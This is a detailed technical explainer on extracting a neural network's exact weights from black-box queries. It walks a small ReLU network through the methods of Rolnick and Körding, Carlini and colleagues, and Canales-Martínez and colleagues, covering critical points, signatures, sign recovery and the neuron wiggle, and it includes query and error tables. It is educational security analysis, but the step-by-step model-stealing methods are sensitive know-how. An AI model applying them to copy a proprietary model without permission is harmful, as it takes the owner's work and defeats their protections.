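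Rolnick and Körding separate the layers much as Daniely and Granot later did, by fitting a hyperplane to neighbouring critical points and testing whether the slope also changes at distant points on it. Neuron 3's line passes this test if one starts at (2, 2) and checks (6, 1). The surface of u fails the test. It follows the line x + y = 0 near (0, 0), but the slope doesn't change at (4, −4), which is also on that line, so the surface must have bent in between. The test depends on their assumption that every switch shows in the output. Without that assumption, a first-layer neuron can fail too. Neuron 3 fails if one checks (−6, 4), which is on its line but lies on the plateau, where its switch doesn't show.

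Carlini and colleagues measure a signature at every critical point as if it belonged to the first layer, and keep the signatures that appear more than once. Neuron 3 gives (1, 4) wherever its switch is visible. But u gives (1, 1) at (0, 0), (−1, 3) at (4, 0) and (1, 0) at (−10/3, 5), because its slope depends on which first-layer neurons are active. In a network this small, u can also give the same signature twice, for instance at (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5), which lie on the same stretch of its surface. The method therefore needs a network with so many linear regions that two random points on a deeper neuron's surface almost never have the same active neurons.

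The attacker must collect enough critical points for every first-layer neuron to appear at least twice. This is the coupon collector's problem of how many random coupons someone must buy to complete a set. If all N neurons in the network are equally likely to turn up, seeing each one takes on the order of N·log N points, and Carlini and colleagues call for many more to get the repeats. Their largest network with several hidden layers has 60 hidden neurons, for which N·ln N is about 246. In practice, neurons are not equally likely to turn up, and one whose surface is short, or mostly hidden like part of neuron 1's, will take longer to find.

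Rolnick and Körding use a similar argument to estimate how many queries the first layer requires. The number of random lines grows with the logarithm of that layer's width, and each line crosses a number of surfaces proportional to the total number of neurons. Fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to the input dimension. If all layers have the same width, the product of these three quantities is only slightly larger than the number of parameters in question.

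The attacker wastes fewer queries on later layers. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate where its critical points fall on any new line. Carlini and colleagues cut the line at these known points and search only the gaps between them, so every critical point they find belongs to a layer they have not yet recovered.

### Why one point shows only part of a deeper neuron

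Suppose the attacker has recovered neurons 1, 2 and 3, including their signs, and now wants the weights that connect them to u. The jump in slope still gives a multiple of u's own slope. But u receives h1, h2 and h3, and the attacker controls only x and y, so a step in either direction changes several of these values at once. The attacker has to work out how each step changes h1, h2 and h3, then solve a system of equations for the weights.

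At (4, 0), u is exactly zero, neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. The output's slope is (0, 0) where u is inactive and (−2, 6) where it is active. If a1 and a2 are the weights from neurons 1 and 2, then

a1·(1, 1) + a2·(1, −1) = (−2, 6),

and the solution is a1 = 2 and a2 = −4. Because neuron 3 is inactive, its weight stays hidden, and the attacker has only a partial signature, (2, −4, ?).

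At (−10/3, 5), which is also on u's surface, neurons 1 and 3 are active and neuron 2 is inactive. The other second-layer neuron, v, is also active, but it contributes the same slope on both sides of u's surface, so it cancels out of the jump, which is (1.5, 0). Solving a1·(1, 1) + a3·(0.5, 2) = (1.5, 0) gives a1 = 2 and a3 = −1, so the partial signature is (2, ?, −1).

In general, each partial signature is scaled by its own unknown factor, so the attacker has to match them on an entry they share. Dividing each signature by its first entry gives (1, −2, ?) and (1, ?, −0.5), which merge into (1, −2, −0.5), half of u's true weights (2, −4, −1). All three first-layer neurons are active on another stretch of u's surface, but the slope there has only two entries, which can't determine three weights. Later researchers ran into the same shortage in deep networks with many inputs.

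Carlini and colleagues say that about half of a layer's neurons are inactive on a typical input. If each of 40 neurons were active half the time, independently of the others, two critical points would on average share 10 entries and cover 30 between them. After ten points, the chance of still missing a particular entry would be about one in a thousand. But a real neuron may be active on only a small part of a deeper neuron's surface. It may then be inactive at every random critical point the attacker finds there, in which case its weight stays unknown however precise the measurements are.

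### Matching partial signatures

Before merging two partial signatures, the attacker also has to know that they belong to the same neuron. The attacker tests this by checking whether multiplying one of them by a single factor makes them agree on all the entries they share. With only one shared entry, some factor always does, so the test can't rule out a wrong match. For example, v is zero at (1, 4.5), where neurons 1 and 3 are active, and its partial signature there is (−3, ?, 5), or (1, ?, −5/3) after dividing by −3. This also merges with u's (1, −2, ?), giving (1, −2, −5/3), which belongs to no neuron in the network.

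When two partial signatures share two or more entries, they can match falsely only if two neurons' weights happen to be in the same proportions on those entries. This is unlikely for real-valued weights, and less likely with each additional shared entry. Partial signatures from the wrong layer usually fail the same test, so the test also removes critical points that belong to deeper layers.

The entries never match exactly because of rounding errors, so Carlini and colleagues link two partial signatures if enough of their entries agree to within 10⁻⁵. They treat each linked group as one neuron. To combine two members of a group, they use the median of the ratios between their entries as the scaling factor, or calculate the factor through a third member if that gives a smaller estimated error. They also avoid dividing by a weight close to zero, which would magnify its rounding error and spread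 it to all the other entries.

### Weights from bends

Rolnick and Körding recover the same weights by measuring how a surface bends. At a critical point of u they know only which way the surface faces, so they know u's slope up to a factor. Where only neuron 1 is active, the surface faces along (1, 1). Across neuron 2's line it faces along (−1, 3). The slope can change there only by a multiple of neuron 2's weights, so

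k·(−1, 3) − (1, 1) = a2·(1, −1),

which only k = 1 and a2 = −2 satisfy. Across neuron 3's line, where the surface faces along (1, 0), the equation k·(1, 0) − (1, 1) = a3·(0.5, 2) gives k = 0.75 and a3 = −0.5. Each crossing thus gives one weight and also fixes the scale on the far side, so the attacker can walk along the surface from one crossing to the next.

The surface of u never crosses neuron 1's line, so the attacker cannot read neuron 1's weight from a bend. In this case the attacker can still deduce it, because where neurons 2 and 3 are inactive, the slope (1, 1) must come entirely from neuron 1. Its weight is therefore 1, and the three weights are (1, −2, −0.5), as before.

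The same points also give the signs of the earlier layer. Suppose the attacker wrongly took neuron 2 to be active on the other side of its line. Neuron 2 would then contribute −2·(−1, 1) = (2, −2) to u's slope on the stretch that faces (1, 1). No weight on neuron 1 could make the total (1, 1), so the assumption must be wrong. Rolnick and Körding turn this comparison into a system of linear equations with one unknown sign per neuron and usually far more equations than unknowns. The method works because the points lie on both sides of the earlier neurons' surfaces.

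In the version published at ICML 2020, Rolnick and Körding added the condition that each neuron's surface is a single connected piece, because otherwise a walk might not reach every crossing. Their experiments recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, some untrained and others trained on MNIST or on 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels. They recovered second layers only in two-layer networks whose first layer had ten neurons. Sometimes a small fraction of the second-layer weights remained unidentified, but the rest were accurate.

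### Keeping errors small

Estimating a slope means subtracting two nearly equal outputs and dividing by a tiny step, which loses many digits of precision. Carlini and colleagues found that this left errors of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer. The errors grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second layer, which could prevent them from recovering the third.

The attacker therefore refines each layer before moving on to the next. Suppose the estimate of neuron 3 is slightly off, with weights (0.5, 2.001) and bias −5. The attacker can compute from this estimate, without any queries, that there should be critical points near (2, 1.999) and (6, 0.9995). Searching a short segment around each one finds the true critical points, (2, 2) and (6, 1). The line through them is 0.5x + 2y = 5, which gives the correct weights up to a factor. Locating a kink by intersecting two lines is much more precise than measuring a slope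 over a tiny step. The two points are also far apart, so a small error in either one barely changes the angle of the line between them.

With more inputs, the attacker needs more points. For a deeper neuron, the attacker first passes each point through the layers already recovered, then solves for the weights that make the neuron's pre-activation zero at every point. This still requires points at which the relevant earlier neurons are active. Carlini and colleagues report that the refinement reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

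Some searches find a different neuron's kink by mistake. Searching a shorter segment makes this less likely but misses the right kink more often. They chose segments so short that about half of the searches failed, because the failures at that length did less harm. They then solved for the weights with a method that tolerates outliers, and kept the old weights if the refined ones were no better.

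### The results of 2020

Carlini and colleagues compared the full attack with the two earlier methods. In the table below, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. The worst-case error is an upper limit on how far the extracted network's output can differ from the original's. The earlier method is Jagielski and colleagues' in the first two rows and Rolnick and Körding's in the next two.

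| Network | Weights | Queries, earlier method | Worst-case error, earlier method | Queries, new method | Worst-case error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^18.2 | 2^4.5 | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^20.2 | 2^5.1 | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 2^22 | 2^−3.4 | 2^16.0 | 2^−38.0 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 2^25 | failed ten times | 2^17.1 | 2^−38.7 |
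| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | not tried | not tried | 2^17.8 | 2^−23.4 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | not tried | not tried | 2^18.5 | 2^−40.4 |

(The paper prints 420 weights for the fourth network, but the layer sizes give 200 + 400 + 20 = 620.)

Extracting the largest network, trained on MNIST, took about three million queries, or 30 per weight, and less than an hour. The copy's output was never off by more than about 0.00000004. The earlier method's worst-case error on a network of this size was about 34, despite near-perfect agreement on test images. This was probably due to an occasional wrong slope estimate. One bad weight barely changes the average precision and may leave the labels of test images unchanged, but it increases the worst-case error.

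According to the paper's summary, its attack needs 100 times fewer queries than earlier work. This holds only for the networks with more than one hidden layer, where the attack used 64 times fewer queries in one case and about 240 times fewer in the other. With one hidden layer, it used two to two and a half times as many queries as the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, but was more precise. The network with three hidden layers had the largest worst-case error of the six despite its small size. This fits the pattern of errors growing from layer to layer, though one network is weak evidence.

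To calculate the worst-case error, Carlini and colleagues matched the extracted neurons to the originals, corrected for scale, and worked out how much the remaining weight differences could change the output. For some networks the matching failed even though the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on almost all of a billion random inputs. They suspected that changes other than reordering and rescaling could also preserve a network's function. Three years later, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* described such changes.

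These figures also depend on the test inputs. The paper's introduction says their coordinates lie between 0 and 1, but its results section describes a ball whose radius equals the input dimension, which Carlini and colleagues consider large enough to reach both sides of every neuron's switching point. On a smaller set, some neurons might never switch, so errors in their weights or signs could go unnoticed.

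Only one of the six networks, 10-20-20-1, has a layer wider than its input. In such a network, the attacker generally can't change one neuron's pre-activation without changing others in its layer, so the simple sign test no longer works. Carlini and colleagues instead tried every combination of signs, about a million for a layer of 20 neurons.

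## Building inputs that put every neuron on both sides, 2020

An attacker can work out from a layer's signatures where each neuron switches, but not which side of that surface is active. *Normal Alignment* (2026) scales every signature so that its first entry is 1, whatever the sign of the original weight. For v in the example network, with weights (−3, 4, 5), this gives (1, −4/3, −5/3), which is −1/3 times the true weights. An attacker who used this signature unchanged would treat v as active exactly where it is inactive.

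The attacker must find the signs of one layer before starting on the next, because the equations for the next layer's weights contain this layer's outputs. According to Liu and colleagues, one wrong sign typically ruins the signatures of the following layer. A layer of d neurons has 2^d possible combinations of signs. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues had a fast method for finding the right combination in networks that narrow quickly, and a much slower method for all other networks. The slower method needs a set of inputs that puts every neuron in the layer on both of its sides.

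### Moving one neuron at a time

The more efficient method extends the sign test that Jagielski and colleagues used on the first layer. In that test, the attacker changes only one neuron's pre-activation and checks whether raising or lowering it changes the output. Carlini and colleagues apply the test to deeper layers by computing preimages, which are inputs that produce chosen values inside the network.

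Neurons 1 and 2 are both active at (4, 0), a critical point of u. A step in the direction (7, 1) changes u by −8 and leaves v unchanged. The output is 3 at both (4, 0) and (4.07, 0.01), but 3.08 at (3.93, −0.01), so u is active on that side. The same method fails at (0, 0), another critical point of u, because only neuron 1 is active there and every step changes u and v together, in the ratio 2 to −3.

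This loss of control gets worse with depth. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, measure it by counting the independent directions in which small changes to the input can move the values entering a layer. If half of a layer's neurons are inactive, the number of directions that get through is at most half the number of neurons, and later layers cannot restore the lost ones. The count usually levels off after a few layers, but by then it is well below the layer's width. They conclude that the preimage method works reliably only if each layer is about half as wide as the one before.

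Carlini and colleagues also point out that a deeper layer receives only non-negative values, so any target output that would need a negative input has no preimage. The method can therefore fail even if no layer is wider than the one before it. The attacker can check for this without any queries by looking for preimages in the part of the network already recovered.

The largest deep network that Carlini and colleagues extracted, 80-40-20-1, halves its width at each hidden layer. They say that almost all interesting networks are expansive, meaning that some hidden layer has more neurons than inputs. Preimages can also fail when the width stays the same from one hidden layer to the next. The image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues studied, for example, has 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

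### Testing a guess

When preimages fail, the attacker guesses all the signs of a layer at once and checks the guess. This is easiest for the last hidden layer, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's values plus a constant. In the example, the last hidden layer consists of u and v. Suppose the attacker has the outputs at four points on the line y = 2.

| x | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
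| 0 | 4 | −12 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | −18 | 11 |
| 10 | −4 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | −9 | 9 | −6 |

With the right signs, u outputs 4, 8, 0 and 0, and v outputs 0, 0, 2 and 9. Solving for the output layer then gives weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 3, which reproduce all four network outputs. If u's sign is flipped, both neurons output zero at the first two points, so the constant would have to be both 7 and 11. The other two wrong guesses also lead to contradictions.

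For an earlier layer, the attacker doesn't know how the output depends on that layer's values. They could extract the whole next layer under each guess and see whether this works, but the number of queries would then grow exponentially along with the number of guesses. Carlini and colleagues instead use a neuron of the next layer whose weights they don't yet know. At every critical point of that neuron its pre-activation is zero, so there must be a fixed set of weights w and a bias b for which

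h(x)·w + b = 0

at all of its critical points x, where h(x) is the list of values that the layer passes on. The attacker computes h(x) from the recovered signatures under each guess, and keeps the guess for which some nonzero w and some b satisfy the equation at every point. One collection of points serves for all the guesses, so testing them needs no further queries.

Here are four critical points of v, with the pre-activations of the first layer.

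| Critical point of v | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2.75) | −1.75 | 0.75 | −10.5 |
| (7, −1) | 7 | 6 | −3.5 |
| (9, 2.5) | 12.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| (0, 31/7) | 5.43 | −6.43 | 3.86 |

With the correct signs, each negative entry becomes zero and the others stay unchanged. The first row gives 0.75·w2 + b = 0. The scale is free, so we can set b to −3, which gives w2 = 4. The second row then gives w1 = −3, and the third gives w3 = 5. The fourth row is consistent with these values, which are v's true weights.

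Now suppose the attacker guesses that neuron 2 is active on the other side. Its values become 0, 0, 0 and 6.43. Every neuron outputs zero in the first row, so b = 0. The second row then gives w1 = 0, the third gives w3 = 0, and the fourth gives w2 = 0. No nonzero solution exists, so the attacker rejects the guess. The other six wrong guesses fail on the same four points.

### Why the points have to be diverse

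Carlini and colleagues call a set of inputs S fully diverse at layer j if, for every neuron η in that layer and for both s = 1 and s = −1, there is an input x in S with

s·V(η; x) ≥ 0,

where V(η; x) is the neuron's pre-activation. In words, every neuron in the layer is on its positive side for at least one input in the set and on its negative side for at least one other. Taken literally, the formula also lets an input exactly on a neuron's surface count for both sides. Such an input can't help with that neuron's sign, because the neuron passes on zero whichever sign the attacker guesses. The paper's informal wording asks for one input where the neuron is positive and one where it is negative, and the test needs this stricter version.

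To see why, suppose a neuron is inactive on every point in the set. If the attacker guesses its sign correctly, it outputs zero at every point. If the attacker guesses wrongly, it outputs positive values, but the equation still holds if we give the neuron a weight of zero and leave the other weights alone, so both signs pass. An attacker with only the first two points in the table would have this problem with neuron 3, which is inactive at both.

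If the neuron is active on every point, guessing the wrong sign makes its computed output zero on all of them, so its column in the system of equations is all zeros. The attacker can then satisfy every equation by giving this neuron a weight of 1 and setting all other weights and the bias to zero. This solution is nonzero, as the test requires, but it contains no information about the next layer. It also works whatever the attacker guesses about the other neurons.

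In both cases, one of the neuron's two signs leaves an empty column, so half of the 2^d guesses pass automatically. This means a single neuron that stays on one side can spoil the test for the whole layer.

The attacker could reject solutions that rely on an empty column. The test would then usually work for a neuron that is always active, because the true equation needs that neuron's contribution, which disappears if the sign is wrong. It still wouldn't distinguish the two signs of a neuron that is always inactive. The attacker could only look for a weight of zero, which the wrong sign would produce, but either sign would also produce it if the neuron had no connection to the next-layer neuron. With points on both sides, the attacker doesn't need these workarounds.

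Some neurons never switch between active and inactive, so no set of inputs can put them on both sides. The attacker finds no critical points for these neurons, and the test doesn't include them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-inactive neurons, which contribute nothing to the output, in their trained networks. They found always-active neurons only in randomly initialised networks that hadn't been trained.

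Besides being diverse, the inputs must give enough different equations. The first and last points in the table are already fully diverse, since the three neurons have the signs (−, +, −) at one and (+, −, +) at the other. But they give only two equations for four unknowns, the three weights and the bias, so every guess has a nonzero solution. A layer of d neurons needs at least d + 1 points, and they must not all repeat the same information. On the stretch of v's surface around (0, −2.75), only neuron 2 is active and it always outputs 0.75, so every point there gives the same equation.

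### Walking along a surface

Random searches may find many critical points without finding enough for any single next-layer neuron, and the attacker doesn't know which points belong to the same neuron. Carlini and colleagues therefore start from one critical point and follow its neuron's surface across the input space, so every point they reach belongs to that neuron.

To find a starting point, the attacker searches along random lines as before and discards every critical point that belongs to a recovered neuron. This does not require knowing the signs of the current layer, because negating a pre-activation of zero leaves it at zero. The remaining points belong to the next layer or a deeper one. To tell which, the attacker moves along the surface from a candidate point and checks where the surface bends. A next-layer surface bends only where it meets a recovered neuron's surface, while a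 deeper one probably bends elsewhere too. If a deeper neuron passes this check by coincidence, the sign test later fails for every guess and the attacker starts again from another point.

Both this check and the walk need the distance to the edge of the current region. Carlini and colleagues call the calculation polytope boundary projection, polytope being their word for a region in which no neuron up to a given layer switches. From an input x in the direction r, the distance is

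Proj(x, r) = min { α ≥ 0 : V(η; x + αr) = 0 for some recovered neuron η }.

This is the first point at which any neuron in the recovered layers switches, including those whose signs are still unknown. The attacker computes this point from the recovered part of the network, without queries.

The walk then goes as follows.

1. At a critical point x* of the chosen neuron, measure the jump in slope. This gives the direction n in which the surface faces. Choose a direction r at right angles to n, so that a step along r stays on the surface.
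2. Compute α = Proj(x*, r) and move to x′ = x* + αr. This is a double-critical point, because it lies both on the chosen neuron's surface and on the surface of a recovered neuron.
3. The chosen surface bends at x′, so continuing straight ahead would leave it. Search instead along a line that runs parallel to the recovered neuron's surface, just beyond it. The kink on this line is a new critical point y of the chosen neuron, and the recovered neuron is now on its other side.
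4. Start again from y, and continue until the points collected are fully diverse.

The walk starts on one side of each neuron's surface in the layer. It has to cross every surface at least once, so a layer of 20 neurons takes at least 20 crossings.

### The walk on v

Start at (0, −2.75), where only neuron 2 is active. The surface of v follows the line x − y = 2.75 here, so the attacker can go in the direction (1, 1) or (−1, −1). After a step of length α in the first direction, the pre-activations are

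- neuron 1: −1.75 + 2α
- neuron 2: 0.75
- neuron 3: −10.5 + 2.5α

Neuron 1's pre-activation reaches zero at α = 0.875 and neuron 3's would reach zero at α = 4.2, while neuron 2's doesn't change. The edge of the region is therefore at (0.875, −1.875), on neuron 1's line. In the direction (−1, −1), no pre-activation ever reaches zero, so the attacker would never reach an edge of the region.

The attacker searches just beyond neuron 1's line, along the parallel line x + y = −0.92, and finds the kink at (0.945, −1.865). It would be at (0.915, −1.835) if the surface had continued straight, but the surface bends because neuron 1 now also contributes to v. The attacker then measures the new slope from that point and continues.

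| Stretch of v's surface | Equation | Signs of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Line at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2.75) to (0.88, −1.88) | 4x − 4y = 11 | −, +, − | neuron 1 |
| (0.88, −1.88) to (11.45, −0.36) | x − 7y = 14 | +, +, − | neuron 3 |
| (11.45, −0.36) to (6.92, 4.92) | 3.5x + 3y = 39 | +, +, + | neuron 2 |
| (6.92, 4.92) to (0, 31/7) | −0.5x + 7y = 31 | +, −, + | none; the walk stops here |

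The set becomes fully diverse only after the third crossing, when neuron 2 first switches off. One point from each of the four stretches is enough for the sign test, and the earlier table lists four such points.

On the third stretch, v's surface also crosses u's surface, near (9.07, 2.42). It doesn't bend there, because u and v are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output. The attacker doesn't stop at this crossing, since the projection considers only recovered neurons. But an attacker who measures the slope too close to the crossing could confuse the two surfaces.

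### Staying on the surface despite rounding

The attacker's estimate of n contains rounding errors, and so does the direction r derived from it. Over a long step, these errors move the attacker off the surface. Suppose that on v's second stretch the attacker starts at (0.945, −1.865) and moves in the direction (7, 1.01) instead of (7, 1). When they reach neuron 3's line, v is about −0.1 instead of zero, so the point is not double-critical.

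Carlini and colleagues correct their direction partway to the edge. After computing the distance α to the edge, they first move only a distance of √α along r, which stops short of the edge as long as α is greater than 1. There they search a short segment in the direction n, across the surface, to find the point x2 where the neuron actually switches. They then take the direction from the starting point through x2 and project along it to the edge. Their refinement of weights uses the same idea.

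Crossing to the other side is also difficult because the original method searches along a line very close to the recovered neuron's surface and parallel to it, which requires knowing that surface's direction to high accuracy. The stable version places a small square around the double-critical point and searches along its four sides. If the square is small enough, its outline should cross exactly two surfaces, each of them twice, giving four critical points. The attacker keeps doubling the size of the square as long as the count is four, and stops when another neuron's surface cuts the outline and raises the count. They then discard the two points on the recovered neuron's surface and continue from the chosen neuron's point on the far side. A larger square puts this point farther from the bend, which gives a more accurate direction for the next stretch.

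At the third crossing of the walk on v, near (6.92, 4.92), a square with horizontal and vertical sides can grow until its sides are about 4.7 long, when u's surface cuts one of its corners. At the first two crossings, a small square has only three visible critical points, because the output is a constant 3 on v's inactive side, which hides half of the recovered neuron's line. The count of four therefore depends on the usual assumption that every switch shows in the output. This should seldom be a problem in larger networks, where an entire layer is rarely inactive.

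### Choosing a direction

In two dimensions, the attacker can only move forwards or backwards along a surface. With 784 inputs, the surface has 783 dimensions, so the attacker can move in endless directions. Choosing directions at random would eventually produce a fully diverse set, but Carlini and colleagues report that choosing them carefully reduces the number of queries by several orders of magnitude.

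The attacker picks a target neuron that has been on only one side so far, preferably one that seems easy to reach. Its pre-activation has the same sign at every point collected, so the attacker needs to push it past zero. The attacker tries 1,000 random directions within the surface and takes the one that brings the pre-activation closest to zero. These trials need no queries because the attacker can compute all of this from the recovered layers.

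The procedure looks only one step ahead, which can fail, as the walk on v shows. Suppose the attacker at (0, −2.75) targets neuron 2, which looks easiest to reach because its pre-activation is only 0.75. This value stays constant along the first stretch, rises to about 9.8 along the second, and falls to zero only on the third. Until late in the walk, no new point is closer to neuron 2's line than the starting point was, so the attacker can't use the rule to choose a direction. The rule works with neuron 3 as the target, because its pre-activation rises steadily from −10.5 to zero over the first two stretches. From there the surface continues to neuron 2's line. An attacker with hundreds of inputs has more ways around such an obstacle, but still doesn't know the shape of the surface ahead.

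In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) observed that the walk to further critical points of a known neuron often worked poorly, and they proposed refinements. Liu and colleagues object that these refinements add many settings to tune and a lot of running time. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, the step that uses this walk to improve precision took 33 times as long as recovering the signatures.

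### A neuron that cannot provide a diverse set

The attacker also has to choose which next-layer neuron to follow, and some choices can't succeed. Neuron 1 is active at every critical point of u, so the set will never be diverse on neuron 1, however far the attacker walks along u's surface.

Suppose the attacker takes one point from each of u's four stretches, (0, 0), (4, 0), (−10/3, 5) and (10, 3). All four guesses with neuron 1 flipped pass the sign test, because its column is then empty. The correct guess also passes, so five of the eight candidates remain, whereas four points on v's surface left only one. If the attacker rejects solutions with an empty column, only the correct guess remains for u too, but the test as Carlini and colleagues state it does not include this rule.

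The attacker can't tell in advance that u is a bad choice, because this depends on u's weights and bias, which are still unknown. But they can see that the walk keeps going without reaching neuron 1's line, and then switch to another neuron. A wide next layer has many others to try, while the example has only v.

### Filling the gaps in signatures

The same walk is also used earlier in the recovery of a layer, to fill gaps in the partial signatures. Gaps often remain even after merging, because some neurons of the previous layer were inactive at every critical point found so far. Carlini and colleagues start from one of these points and walk towards regions where the missing neurons are active. Liu and colleagues call this a targeted search.

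Suppose the attacker has recovered the first layer, including its signs, and knows one critical point of v, (0, 31/7). Neurons 1 and 3 are active there, which gives the partial signature (1, ?, −5/3). To find the weight from neuron 2, the attacker walks back along v's surface. On the next stretch all three neurons are active, but the slope has only two entries, too few to determine three weights. On the stretch after that, at (7, −1), neurons 1 and 2 are active and the partial signature is (1, −4/3, ?). Combining the two partial signatures gives the complete signature, (1, −4/3, −5/3). The last stretch of the walk, around (0, −2.75), would not have helped, because only neuron 2 is active there and a single weight with an unknown scale can't be compared with the others.

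These two partial signatures share only one entry, so if they had come from random searches, the attacker could not have been sure that they belonged to the same neuron. The walk shows that they do, provided the attacker stayed on one neuron's surface throughout.

Filling gaps requires less of the inputs than finding signs does, because each neuron in the previous layer must be active at some critical point but need not be inactive at another. The surface of u is enough for this, since it reaches the active side of all three first-layer neurons, although it can't provide a fully diverse set. If a neuron's surface never reaches the active side of an earlier neuron, no walk along it will reveal the weight between the two neurons. This problem became important once researchers attacked deeper networks.

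### Few queries, many guesses

Carlini and colleagues estimate that sign recovery takes a linear number of queries and an exponential amount of computation. The walk uses the queries, while most of the computation is spent testing 2^d guesses, each of which requires solving a system of linear equations. For their 10-20-20-1 network, the entire attack used about 140,000 queries, less than a seventh of the number of sign combinations for one of its two hidden layers.

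Every additional neuron doubles the number of guesses. At a million guesses per second, a layer of 20 neurons would take about one second, a layer of 40 almost 13 days and a layer of 60 more than 36,000 years. Each 256-neuron layer in the image classifier of Canales-Martínez and colleagues would require about 10^77 guesses.

Rolnick and Körding avoid guessing the signs by solving linear equations for them. Carlini and colleagues searched for the signs instead, but got further, to 20 neurons per layer, because they could keep their errors small enough. Canales-Martínez and colleagues saw the missing signs, one bit per neuron, as the main reason the 2020 attack took exponential time. In 2023 they replaced the guessing with polynomial-time methods.

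## Finding signs without trying every combination, 2023 to 2024

Canales-Martínez and colleagues presented a faster way of finding signs at the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2024. They kept the 2020 method for recovering signatures. To find the signs, they solved one system of equations for each of the first two hidden layers and a different system for the last hidden layer. For the layers in between, they used a statistical test called the neuron wiggle.

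### Solving for a whole layer at once

Suppose the attacker has the signatures of u and v in the example network but doesn't know the signs. From the signatures they can compute

- û = h1 − 2h2 − 0.5h3 − 1, which is half of u
- v̂ = h1 − (4/3)h2 − (5/3)h3 + 1, which is −1/3 of v

At (5, 1), û is 2 and v̂ is 16/3, so both neurons look active, although v is really −16 and the second neuron is therefore inactive. Near this point, the change in the output is a coefficient c1 times the change in û plus a coefficient c2 times the change in v̂. An inactive neuron doesn't affect the output, so its coefficient must be zero.

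The attacker finds the coefficients by taking small steps. Raising x by 0.01 changes û by −0.01 and v̂ by about −0.0033, and the output falls from 7 to 6.98. Raising y by 0.01 instead changes û by 0.03 and v̂ by about 0.0233, and the output rises to 7.06. Dividing by 0.01 gives two equations:

- −c1 − (1/3)·c2 = −2
- 3·c1 + (7/3)·c2 = 6

From three queries, the attacker finds that c1 = 2 and c2 = 0. So u is active where û is positive, which means û has the right sign. But v is inactive where v̂ is positive, so the attacker has to flip the sign of v̂.

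For a layer of d neurons, the method takes d + 1 queries and solves one linear system,

f(x + Δk) − f(x) = c · yk, for k = 1, …, d,

where yk lists the changes in the layer's computed pre-activations after the step Δk. The older test, which moves one neuron at a time, needs a separate system for every neuron.

The equations determine c only if d of them are independent, so the attacker must be able to move the values entering the layer in at least d independent directions around x. At (1, 1), where only neuron 1 is active, every step changes û and v̂ by the same amount. The attacker learns only that c1 + c2 = 2, which doesn't show whether either coefficient is zero.

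If no layer is wider than the one before, the method usually works for the first two hidden layers, because the attacker can compute an input that makes every first-layer neuron active. Each later layer typically has to be half as wide as the one before, as with the older test. Canales-Martínez and colleagues measured the available directions in their image classifier, which has 256 neurons in each hidden layer. On random inputs, an average of 127 directions remained after the first layer, 80 after the second and 68 after the fourth, with no further drop in later layers.

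### The neuron wiggle

The wiggle doesn't need full control of a layer. The attacker takes a small step from a critical point of one neuron, chosen to change that neuron's pre-activation as much as possible, and then takes the opposite step from the same point. The neuron's change reaches the output only on the side where the neuron is active, because the ReLU blocks it on the other side. The attacker therefore concludes that the neuron is active on the side where the output changes more.

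A neuron's pre-activation changes most when the values entering its layer move parallel to its weights. The signature gives this direction up to sign, and a wrong sign only swaps the forward and backward steps. The attacker can't always move the values in exactly this direction, because some earlier neurons are inactive. The attacker therefore projects the signature onto the reachable directions and calculates which input step produces the projected change.

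At (4, 0), a critical point of u, neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is not, so the signature (1, −2, −0.5) becomes (1, −2, 0). The step (−0.02, 0.06) matches this pattern, raising h1 and lowering h2 by twice as much. It raises the output from 3 to 3.4, while the opposite step leaves the output at 3, so u is active on the side the first step reaches. The wiggle also works at (0, 0), where the one-neuron-at-a-time test failed.

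Neither point has any noise, because v is inactive at both. At (−10/3, 5), v is active. The right step there, (0.1, −0.04), raises u by 0.15 and lowers v by 0.33. Because v counts negatively in the output, both changes raise the output, by 0.48 in total. The opposite step affects the output only through v, and the output falls by 0.33. The right step changes the output more, so the attacker gets the right sign.

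They would get the wrong sign if v's outgoing weight were 1 instead of −1. The forward step would then change the output by 0.15 − 0.33 = −0.18 and the backward step by 0.33. In general, the output changes by the signal plus the noise on the active side and by minus the noise on the inactive side. If the signal and noise have the same sign, the larger change is always on the active side. If they have opposite signs, the larger change is on the active side only when the signal is more than twice as large as the noise.

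The attacker therefore repeats the wiggle at many critical points of the same neuron and takes a majority vote. Here is the vote on u in the altered network, where v has an outgoing weight of 1.

| Critical point of u | Step | Change in u | Change in output from v | Output change, forwards | Output change, backwards | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | right |
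| (4, 0) | (−0.02, 0.06) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | right |
| (−10/3, 5) | (0.1, −0.04) | 0.15 | −0.33 | −0.18 | 0.33 | wrong |
| (10, 3) | (−0.076, 0.046) | 0.374 | −0.128 | 0.246 | 0.128 | right |

The right sign wins by three votes to one. Canales-Martínez and colleagues call the majority's share, here 0.75, the confidence level.

The exhaustive test of 2020 needed inputs on both sides of every neuron's surface in the layer. In the wiggle, the two opposite steps already put inputs on both sides of the target neuron's surface, and the other neurons can stay where they are. But the vote needs critical points from many linear regions. Points further up u's surface from (−10/3, 5) with the same active neurons repeat the same wrong vote. In a deep network, a new region usually changes which later neurons are active, and therefore how strongly the signal and the noise reach the output.

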